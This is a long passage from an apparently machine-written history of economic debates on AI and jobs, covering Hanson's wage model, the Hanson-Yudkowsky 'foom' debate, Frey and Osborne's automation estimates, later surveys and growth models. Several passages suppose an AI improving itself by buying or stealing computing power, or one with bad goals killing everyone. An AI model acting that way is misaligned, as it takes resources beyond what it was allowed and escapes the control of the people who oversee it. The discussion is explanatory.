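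The wage peaks at about $123 in the eighth year. Computers get cheaper at a constant rate throughout, and before the peak this helps raise the worker's pay.

Growth speeds up because production now depends much more on computers, which improve quickly. The exponent on computers in the production function rises from 0.02 to 0.27 when machines take over labour's role. Output then grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers more than doubles each year, so output per worker falls if the machines count as workers. People who own a constant share of the capital get richer as fast as the economy grows, but people with only their labour to sell may not earn enough to live on.

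In Hanson's wage model, machines don't have to improve their own design or be smarter than people. Computers get cheaper at the same rate before and after the machine workers arrive. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that Hanson had not modelled an agent smarter than any human, or asked whether such an agent could invent even smarter ones.

Hanson also tried a variant in which technology improves as firms gain experience of production. If machines take over enough work to reduce α from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating. These results are hard to trust because they change so much when machines take over 1% of the economy. Hanson preferred the version with fixed rates, which he considered conservative.

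That version is conservative about technology but generous about machines, which investors can build instantly and which never wear out. It also assumes that computer prices keep halving while the number of machine workers more than doubles every year, even though each one needs chips and electricity. And raising all three exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months, so the 45% is better read as an illustration than a forecast. The fall in wages follows from weaker assumptions, namely that machines can do all the work and keep getting cheaper, and that investors can build enough of them.

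Hanson also cited his own projection from the history of world growth, which gave a median forecast that around 2025 the world economy would start doubling every one to two years. He stressed that the forecast was uncertain. In 2025 the world economy was still growing by only a few percent a year.

### Ranking jobs by human advantage

In the simple model, machines become competitive in every job at the same time. Hanson therefore built a second version that ranks jobs by how much more productive people are in them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is small, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs where the human advantage is larger. In jobs at the boundary, a person and a machine cost the same for the same output. If people in those jobs are three times as productive as a machine that costs $40 a day, their wage is $120 a day.

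Wages therefore depend on how fast the cost of machines falls compared with how fast the human advantage at the border rises. In Hanson's example, the advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. In that time the cost of a machine falls to a quarter of its starting level and the human advantage at the border triples, so the wage falls by a quarter even though output per person more than doubles.

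Hanson thought wages could keep rising if humans had an enormous advantage in the last few jobs, or if customers insisted on a human being, perhaps for the status of having a person serve them. If such services kept labour's share at 5%, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with it. But if the share dropped from 25% to 5% all at once, wages would first fall by four-fifths and take more than five years to recover, even at the new growth rate.

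The model does not produce unemployment, because everyone who wants a job at the going wage can have one. Hanson expects people to work fewer hours once pay becomes negligible. He does not consider new kinds of jobs, which are central to economists' standard reply to fears of automation.

### The argument about "foom"

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. The posts make up most of their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's ability. Dai and Crowley, in a wiki entry with the same title, mention a rematch before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011.

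Yudkowsky expected a single AI to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours, mostly by its own efforts. For example, programmers might ask an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such a method itself. If it finds a better one, it can install it and go on to the next problem with an improved mind.

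Yudkowsky called this "recursive self-improvement" and wanted to reserve the term for an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with. He objected when people said humanity had been recursively improving itself since it invented farming, because farming fed more inventors but didn't change how their brains worked. The term has since broadened to cover AI systems that do an AI company's research. By 2013 Yudkowsky was himself discussing AIs that write their successors, build better chip factories or earn money to rent more computers.

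Yudkowsky compared the feedback from an AI improving itself to interest on a bond that pays $10 a year. The owner's total earnings grow linearly if the interest is spent, but exponentially if it is used to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky argued that human knowledge already grew roughly exponentially, even though nobody could reinvest it in a better brain. Once an AI could do so, he expected progress either to explode or to stop almost at once, as it does when a compiler makes its own code run faster but cannot repeat the gain. Progress would continue at a moderate speed only if diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which he thought very unlikely.

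Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that progress takes thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the comparison absurd, because a mouse does not redesign the mind of the person using it. Engelbart's team still had to do its own thinking, which was the bottleneck. The team's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that help researchers, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace them.

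Hanson also distrusted the mathematics. A model that includes only two things that speed each other up can produce growth that runs to infinity. In real economies, dozens of factors change together and several such feedback loops run at once, but the usual result is steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. This criticism also applies to Solomonoff's equations. Yudkowsky replied that minds could not redesign themselves in the past, so past trends leave out this new loop. That is a good reason not to extrapolate the trends with confidence, but it does not show that the new loop is strong, as Yudkowsky's forecast of weeks or hours requires.

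### One system or a whole economy

Hanson found it hardest to accept that one project would leave all the others behind. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating knowledge, developers can buy, copy and share that knowledge, and the whole industry advances. One project could pull far ahead only by finding a rapid series of deep insights into how to design a mind. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it a million times as effective, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research.

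Yudkowsky answered that design matters more than knowledge. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours and share about 95% of our DNA, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He also noticed that Hanson's case left a gap, because AIs may together pull ahead of people even if no AI pulls ahead of the others. This second point matters more for workers, and Hanson's own wage model supports it.

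Hanson illustrated his view with emulations, which his 1994 article called uploads. He thought dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leading group would probably be no more than about a year ahead. It would start selling emulations when they cost much less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Customers might need months or years to get official approval and reorganise their workplaces.

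On this account, the best-paid workers would face competition first. An emulation that cost $200,000 a year could undercut a top lawyer, but not the lawyer's secretary. Wiener had expected the reverse, because he was thinking of machines that could do only routine work.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, doubted that the leading firm would sell its emulations at all. He argued that they would do research for less than human researchers charged, so the firm could rent computers and run millions of copies to work on making emulations cheaper. Hanson replied that the firm would then give up the rent customers would have paid for the same emulations. Shulman answered that selling would risk letting the secret out, whereas a firm that kept it would get a far higher return on research than anyone else.

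When people would lose their jobs also depends on which side is right. If the leader sells its emulations, employers start replacing workers while emulations are still expensive, and everyone can see it happening. If the leader keeps them for research, most workers notice nothing until the machines are much better and cheaper. Shulman suggested that the leader could meanwhile fund itself by selling books, music and games online without revealing who had made them, so writers and musicians might lose income to machines without knowing it.

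Hanson's argument about markets applies to any AI that a company can sell and its rivals can imitate, not only to emulations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retrospective, compares the gradual change Hanson expected to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

### Returns on thinking

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a problem economists could work on. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more an AI improves by using its thinking to get better algorithms, faster processors or more computing power.

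He illustrated the importance of these returns with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which took place in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, and k was the average number of neutrons that each one led to. The reaction died away if k was below 1 and grew if k was above 1. Enrico Fermi's team let k reach 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

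The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Without them, k was 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 28 minutes' growth would have taken less than two seconds. Fermi knew this because he understood the atoms, and he could not have learnt it by extending a graph of past neutron levels. Yudkowsky argued that forecasters need to know how a process works, and that nobody knew this about intelligence. He said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

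He described three cases:

- In a "fizzle", each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size. A thousandfold increase in effort might bring only ten times the benefit, and reinvesting that benefit would add almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", the returns are just high enough to keep growth going. AIs gradually do more of the world's thinking, and the economy might come to double every month to every year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
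- In an "explosion", an AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He reasoned that if a blind process working at a roughly steady rate could keep making better brains without sharply diminishing returns, an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

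The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2008 that selection for intelligence may have intensified among our ancestors, in which case steady progress could hide rising difficulty. The evidence also stops at the human level, so it doesn't show how hard the next step is. Much of what people can do that chimpanzees can't depends on knowledge that accumulated long after the modern brain evolved, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

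Computer chess gives mixed evidence on whether an AI's self-improvement would fizzle out. Multiplying a program's computing power by a constant factor adds only a constant number of points to its rating, which is some evidence that it would. But Yudkowsky noted that chess software had recently improved much faster than the hardware, which suggests that better ideas can make up for poor returns on computing power. However, human programmers had most of those ideas. Chess also has fixed rules and lets a program test a new idea in seconds, while AI research may need long experiments on expensive computers.

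Yudkowsky still favoured an intelligence explosion, but he asked for formulas that historical evidence could refute. Economists later built growth models that include both automated production and automated research.

### How long unemployment could last

The two views have very different implications for unemployment. In the worked example of Hanson's model, a legal minimum wage of $60 a day would shut people out of work about two years after their pay peaked. Retraining would not help them, because machines could do the other jobs for the same price, and waiting would make things worse. Ranking the jobs spreads the change over more years but does not reverse it unless people keep a large advantage in some jobs.

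Unemployment would then be permanent, but it need not leave people poor. Paying everyone their old wage would take a quarter of output when the fast growth began, about 7% after three years and less than 3% after five, provided that the taxes did not slow investment. The dangerous period would be the first few years, before governments had arranged the payments. Emulations would make redistribution harder, since they might claim a share too. Shulman warned that dividing income equally among people and a vast number of emulations would leave people with less than they needed to live on.

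In Yudkowsky's scenario, the intelligence explosion would be over before most employers could install new systems. Governments usually count the unemployed once a month, so the explosion might not affect the published figures until it had ended. Ordinary automation could still put people out of work for years beforehand, and Yudkowsky discussed robots and unemployment in a separate essay in 2013. But after an explosion, whether people had work, or an income without it, would depend on the most powerful AI's goals. Yudkowsky therefore worked mostly on how to give an AI the right goals.

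In the fizzle case, most skilled workers keep their jobs because an AI as clever as a person costs more than employing one. Bowden made the same argument against Good in 1962. Long-lasting mass unemployment is therefore most likely in the middle case, where machines become cheap enough to replace people but improve slowly enough for the existing economy, with its employers and wages, to survive.

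## Forecasts of lost jobs and of superintelligence, 2013–2023

American unemployment was still above 7% in the summer of 2013, four years after the Great Recession ended, and some economists suspected machines were part of the reason. That September, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published an estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Their estimate became one of the most quoted figures in the debate about automation.

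### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists had usually assumed that computers could do only routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that machine learning had removed this limit. They thought that, with enough data, computers could already do almost any task that did not involve three "engineering bottlenecks": handling objects in cluttered places, doing creative work, and using social skills such as persuasion.

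Frey and Osborne took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they were most confident about and labelled each one 1 if existing equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

They then described each occupation by nine O*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks, including originality, negotiation and manual dexterity. On the dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high. A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings went with the labels. It gave every occupation a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

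P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. To test the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the program ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This result shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but if the researchers had misjudged what computers could do, the program would have learned their mistakes.

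Finally, Frey and Osborne counted the people in each occupation in 2010. They found that 47% of American workers were in occupations with at least a 70% probability of automation, 19% were in those between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in those below 30%. The high-risk group included most transport, office and factory workers.

Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do the high-risk jobs within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count new jobs. A 2013 summary under their names, *Improving technology now means that nearly 50 percent of occupations*, was less careful and warned that "whole occupations may soon be made obsolete".

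The forecast did not involve an intelligence explosion. Frey and Osborne put scientists and engineers in the low-risk group because their work needs creativity, so people would go on designing the machines. They expected automation to slow after the first wave, until engineers overcame the bottlenecks. They considered brain emulation, the technology in Hanson's scenario, and cited him for the view that its effect on employment would be vast, but thought it unlikely to arrive within a decade or two.

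### Occupations and the tasks inside them

The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Using the same 70% threshold, they estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had been given a 92% chance, but only 4% of them worked without either.

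Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with these tasks and other factors such as education, then predicted a new probability for each worker. Most of the extreme probabilities moved towards the middle. In a later version, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), they calculated that allowing for differences within occupations reduced the American figure from 38% to 9%, all else equal.

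That explanation may be wrong. Coelli and Borland (2019) pointed out in *Behind the headline number* that the survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which hides differences within each group. Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a 95% risk and the other with 35%. If the occupations are counted separately, half the workers are above the threshold. If the data combine the two, every worker may get a probability near 65%, and none counts as high risk. They thought this averaging accounted for most of the gap.

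The 9% figure also starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it is not an independent judgement of what computers can do. Arntz and her colleagues were right that few jobs consist entirely of tasks a machine can do, but their figure is as sensitive to the method as the one they criticised.

Coelli and Borland found that lowering Frey and Osborne's threshold from 70% to 50% raised the share of jobs at risk to 64%, while raising it to 90% reduced the share to 31%. They also questioned Frey and Osborne's labels, which marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable although the job includes interviewing staff and giving advice. The program also gave higher risks to occupations that needed more manual dexterity, even though dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck to automation.

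### How the forecast has fared

ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) treated the figure as a forecast that technology would probably eliminate 47% of American jobs within 20 years. Nothing close to that happened in the first decade, but Frey and Osborne had forecast what computers would be able to do, and a job can survive for many years after a machine becomes able to do it. A fairer test is whether employment did worse in the occupations they rated as at high risk of automation.

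Coelli and Borland found that employment grew slightly more slowly in the high-risk occupations than in the others from 2013 to 2018, by about 7% compared with 11%. But once they took account of how routine each occupation was, Frey and Osborne's probabilities did little to explain which occupations grew. The new method had therefore added little to the older idea it was meant to replace, which was based on how routine a job is. One high-risk occupation, personal care aides, grew from 1.14 million workers to more than two million.

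The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that 14% of jobs across its members were at high risk of automation. Its *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall, which fits the standard view that automation moves work between occupations without reducing the total.

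*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) is a more recent check that covers the arrival of generative AI. Its authors, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bankers Association, matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to 70 occupations and compared employment in 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the medium-risk ones, and rose by an average of 8% in the low-risk ones. These averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%, while jobs for models rose by 131%, and without the models the high-risk average would have been a fall of about 6%. The pandemic also disrupted many of these occupations, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much of the change was due to machines.

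Frey and Osborne's ranking was therefore somewhat useful for predicting which occupations would grow slowly, but the 47% figure was a poor predictor of job losses. Their list of safe work has proved less accurate than the ranking. They gave writers and authors a 4% risk of automation, and expected computers to complement creative scientists and engineers for some time. Broady and her colleagues report that generative AI has since weakened all three bottlenecks, and list writing, editing and programming among the occupations most exposed to it. If creative work is easier to automate than Frey and Osborne thought, machines could take over AI research while many manual jobs remain, which makes an intelligence explosion before mass unemployment more plausible than their ranking implied.

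### Yudkowsky's case against blaming AI

In the same summer, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI was causing unemployment at the time. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the standard economic reply that automation had caused job losses for centuries without causing lasting unemployment. He therefore thought that something else must have gone wrong with "re-employment", the process by which people find new jobs.

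Yudkowsky's main evidence was the timing. The recession began with a financial crisis, and automation did not suddenly advance in 2008. After earlier recessions, jobs had returned once total spending recovered. This time, spending in the United States was back to its old level, but many of the jobs had not come back. Yudkowsky asked why people could not get back at least the jobs they used to have if machines had not suddenly improved.

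Yudkowsky also pointed out that German unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, after labour market reforms, although Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States. Most automation did not use AI, and spreadsheets and online shopping had affected far more jobs than machine learning had. He suggested other possible causes of unemployment, including central banks that allowed spending to fall, licensing rules that kept people out of trades, and the loss of benefits when poor people earned more. He was not sure which mattered most.

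One commenter replied that steady technological progress can still cause sudden job losses, because firms may delay layoffs until a recession gives them a reason. The commenter also doubted that everyone could retrain, giving the example of a willing young man with an IQ of 70 whom no employer would hire. Yudkowsky answered that such people had jobs in 1920, so something must have changed since then.

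The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the Industrial Revolution took more than fifty years to bring British workers large wage gains. Kevin Drum, in *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (Mother Jones, 2013), argued that the past was a poor guide because the new machines would also do mental work, and so would fill the new jobs. Yudkowsky accepted that this might happen one day, but pointed out that machines that did not yet exist could not be causing current unemployment.

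Later events support his view of the unemployment of 2013. The American unemployment rate had fallen to about 3.6% by the late 2010s, while automation continued. It could hardly have fallen so far if the machines of 2013 had made millions of people permanently unemployable.

### Why an explosion might prevent mass unemployment

Yudkowsky then considered whether AI would cause mass unemployment in the future. If machines slowly passed the equivalent of an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, he expected pay to rise at first and later collapse, roughly as Hanson's wage model predicts. But he guessed "a moderately strong 'No'" because he did not think progress would be that slow.

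He reasoned that only a very capable, general AI could take over nearly all the work people can do. Such an AI could probably improve itself, and it could rewrite its own code much faster than businesses could buy and install new technology. The intelligence explosion would then be over before machines had put most people out of work.

After that, he thought, the question of jobs would hardly make sense, because people would not be left poor and looking for work in an economy run by machines. A superintelligence would not need customers or money, since it could build whatever it wanted. If its designers had failed to give it good goals, it might kill everyone for raw materials, "after which human unemployment would be zero". If they had succeeded, people would live well without jobs.

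Karnofsky supports the first step, noting that AI could keep even three million people out of work for good only if it outperformed them at essentially every valuable task. He gives care work and intricate manual work as examples of jobs people could still move into. The weaker step is the claim that self-improvement would be much faster than adoption. AI research might need long experiments and new chips, as Hanson's side of the debate suggested, and employers can start using software before it is good enough to improve itself.

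Change since 2013 looks more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. Broady and her colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had reached about 10% of the world's population by July 2025. So a great many people were using fairly general AI before any intelligence explosion. An explosion could still come, but employers have had years to adapt their workplaces, and Yudkowsky's scenario left little time for that.

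He allowed that moderately advanced AI might add to unemployment if workers who lost their jobs still had trouble finding new ones, though he did not expect to see this within 15 years. Even then, he would have blamed economic policy more than AI.

### Bostrom on horses, wages and capital

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the intelligence explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that machines would probably go quickly from human-level intelligence to far beyond it, which might allow a single project to take control of the world. He discussed work mainly when considering the alternative, a world in which many powerful groups compete and a market for labour still exists.

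Like Leontief, Bostrom thought machines could replace workers as tractors had replaced horses, because anyone could copy a trained machine worker at little cost. Owners would keep making copies until the wage fell to roughly the cost of running one more, which might be far less than a person needs to live on. People would keep jobs mainly where customers simply preferred that a human do the work.

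The low wage would apply to machines too. Bostrom worried that if machine minds were conscious, vast numbers of them might work constantly for just enough income to keep running. His worry follows Thomas Malthus's idea that a population grows until its members can barely support themselves, except that these workers could multiply in minutes.

Bostrom argued that an important difference between people and horses is that people own capital. Owners of capital had received roughly 30% of world income, and workers the rest. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners of capital, since the machines are capital. If world income also grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, income from capital would rise from 30 to almost 1,000, about thirty-three times as much. Even someone with modest savings could become rich without working, and a small tax could support people with no savings.

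This result depends on who owns the capital and whether they can keep it. Many people own almost nothing, and a pension fund helps only its members. The machines might also acquire property, or whoever controls them might take everyone else's. Hanson and Moravec had relied on similar assumptions about ownership. Bostrom devoted most of his book to the problem of controlling superintelligent machines, and if that problem isn't solved, shares in the companies that make them would offer little protection.

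### Ford's different priority

Ford, who had argued that cheap copies undermine comparative advantage, put the two dangers in the opposite order. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) he imagined the mass market as a tunnel of moving lights, each representing a consumer and shining in proportion to what that person could spend. As machines replaced workers, the workers' lights would dim and businesses would lose customers. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015) he argued that software was starting to threaten educated workers as well, and proposed a guaranteed basic income.

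Ford discussed superintelligence and the singularity in a late chapter of that book, but his argument about unemployment did not depend on them. In his view, specialised programs with no general intelligence could cause mass unemployment if together they did most of the predictable work that people were paid for. Yudkowsky and Ford therefore disagreed about how capable machines must be before displaced workers cannot find other work.

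Employment grew in every country in the OECD's comparison between 2012 and 2019, which counts against Ford's expectation of job losses from that decade's machines. Ford also feared that demand would collapse, but as Moravec had noticed, the owners of the machines can spend their profits. But the disagreement with Yudkowsky is still unresolved for later machines. A program can do office work without being able to improve itself, and if enough such programs arrived close together, people could lose jobs faster than they could move into the care work and manual trades Karnofsky had in mind.

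### What AI researchers expected

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller also ran a survey that asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2040. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on general AI, and that only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited researchers in the field.

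Other surveys gave later dates. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, and more than nine in ten thought it was over 25 years away or would never happen. Walsh asked experts and the public which of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled were at risk of automation. The experts thought fewer were at risk than the public did, and expected human-level machines later.

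The longest series of surveys, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, went to researchers who had published at major AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, in which 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey of 2023. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

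| Year of survey | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | All occupations fully automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Only some respondents answered each question. In 2023, for example, 774 gave dates for the automation of all occupations. The forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The surveys recorded opinions held at the time, and many forecasts made in 2026 give far earlier dates.

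### The gap between tasks and occupations

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the forecast dates for these two milestones should be almost the same. In the surveys, they are about 70 to 100 years apart.

Respondents who followed the instructions had no reason to give a later date because of slow adoption. Hospitals and courts might take decades to replace people with machines that could do their jobs, but the question was when machines could be built to do each job. Respondents were told to "*Think feasibility, not adoption*" and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member. Some may have thought about adoption anyway.

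The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which directed their attention to the hardest cases. The phrase "every task" is more abstract, and people may have pictured a very clever computer without considering physical work such as plumbing.

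The answers about when AI researchers' jobs could be automated also suggest a framing effect. In 2016, respondents expected this to happen decades after machines could do every task, even though AI research is one of those tasks. Beliefs about adoption or about physical work being hard to automate cannot reconcile the two dates.

In a third survey, published as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human work machines could do. The median respondent thought 21.5% was already feasible, and gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. So researchers expected the last tasks to take much longer than the rest. This may explain why full automation seems remote when people think about particular jobs, but it cannot explain the gap in Grace's surveys, because "every task" in those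 surveys already includes the last ones.

Framing is therefore the better explanation for most of the gap, though some researchers may also have been thinking about adoption. It is hard to say which date was closer to what the researchers believed. Many probably hadn't worked out their views in enough detail to keep the wording from affecting their answers, which is a reason to give neither date much weight.

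Respondents to Grace's surveys also judged a version of the explosion argument: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2016, 29% of those who answered thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance.

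The gap is even harder to defend if one accepts this argument. If machines could do every task in 2047, they could also do the research needed to build better robots. If that research then became ten times faster, work that would have taken 69 years would take about seven.

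## Growth models with automated production and automated research, 2015–2025

In Grace's surveys, AI researchers judged whether technological progress would explode if machines did nearly all research. From about 2015, economists built growth models to find out what an explosion would require and how it would affect wages. In Hanson's earlier model, machines could produce goods, but the pace of invention was fixed.

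### The condition for acceleration

Most of these models use some version of one equation:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the new knowledge that researchers add each year, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas, partly because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the field is running out of easy discoveries.

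Now suppose machines do the research and their number grows in proportion to A. This could happen because better software lets the same chips run more machine researchers, or because better technology makes the economy richer and firms buy more machines. With suitable units, R equals A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^(λ + φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, A^(λ + φ − 1). This rate is constant if λ + φ is 1 and rises as knowledge accumulates if the sum is more than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. The sum λ + φ is the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use.

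With a sum of 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. With a sum of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first again takes 12 months, the next three take about 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months, and the tenth takes about three and a half.

The second series ends in finite time. Call its total length T and the ratio between doublings r:

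T = 12 + 12r + 12r² + …

Multiplying every term by r gives the same series without its first term, so rT = T − 12, and T = 12/(1 − r). When r is 0.87, T is about 93 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though the equation would stop applying before then, as with Solomonoff's infinity point. When r is 1.15, the terms keep growing and there is no finite total.

People have kept technology growing steadily mainly by adding researchers. With human researchers, the long-run growth rate of technology is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/(1 − φ). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of these models, uses an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that this ratio is about one-third for the whole economy. Research effort must then grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%, which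 is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find.

Growth accelerates only if the ratio is above 1, which is the same condition as before. If λ is 0.5, a ratio of one-third implies that φ is −0.5. λ + φ is then zero, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. On this estimate, automating research alone would not cause an explosion, though estimates for chips and AI software are above 1.

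The estimates come from human research, and machines might do better. Trammell and Korinek, like Good, point out that people exchange information slowly, whereas a company could build one larger machine. A growing profession also has to recruit less able people, but a company can copy its best machine. But research may need experiments that must be run one after another, or information that only real economic activity generates. In either case, extra machine researchers would eventually add very little.

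Even if acceleration could not sustain itself, switching to machine researchers could bring a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million machine researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months.

### Tasks that hold growth back

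In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, and people spend the savings on things whose production is harder to make more efficient. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their main model, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the tasks with the slowest productivity growth limit output.

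*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a formula for how much automation can raise output. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines do 90% of tasks instantly and for free, output rises tenfold when the number of people doing each remaining task stays the same. It rises a hundredfold if all the other workers move to those tasks too. Faster machines can't raise output any further, because they already do their tasks instantly.

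Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%, but growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the little that still needs human labour. If automation is too fast relative to investment, labour's share instead falls to zero.

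The same bottleneck applies to research. If some essential research tasks always need people, a single wave of automation raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. If machines do all the research, Aghion and colleagues find that output reaches infinity in finite time whenever φ is above zero, which is equivalent to λ + φ exceeding 1 because they set λ to 1. If machines produce all the goods but do none of the research, growth accelerates without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

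If tasks are easier to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 1, automating only part of production and research can be enough for an explosion. Charles Jones has since marked the original proof of this result as wrong and linked to replacement proofs by Trammell and by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

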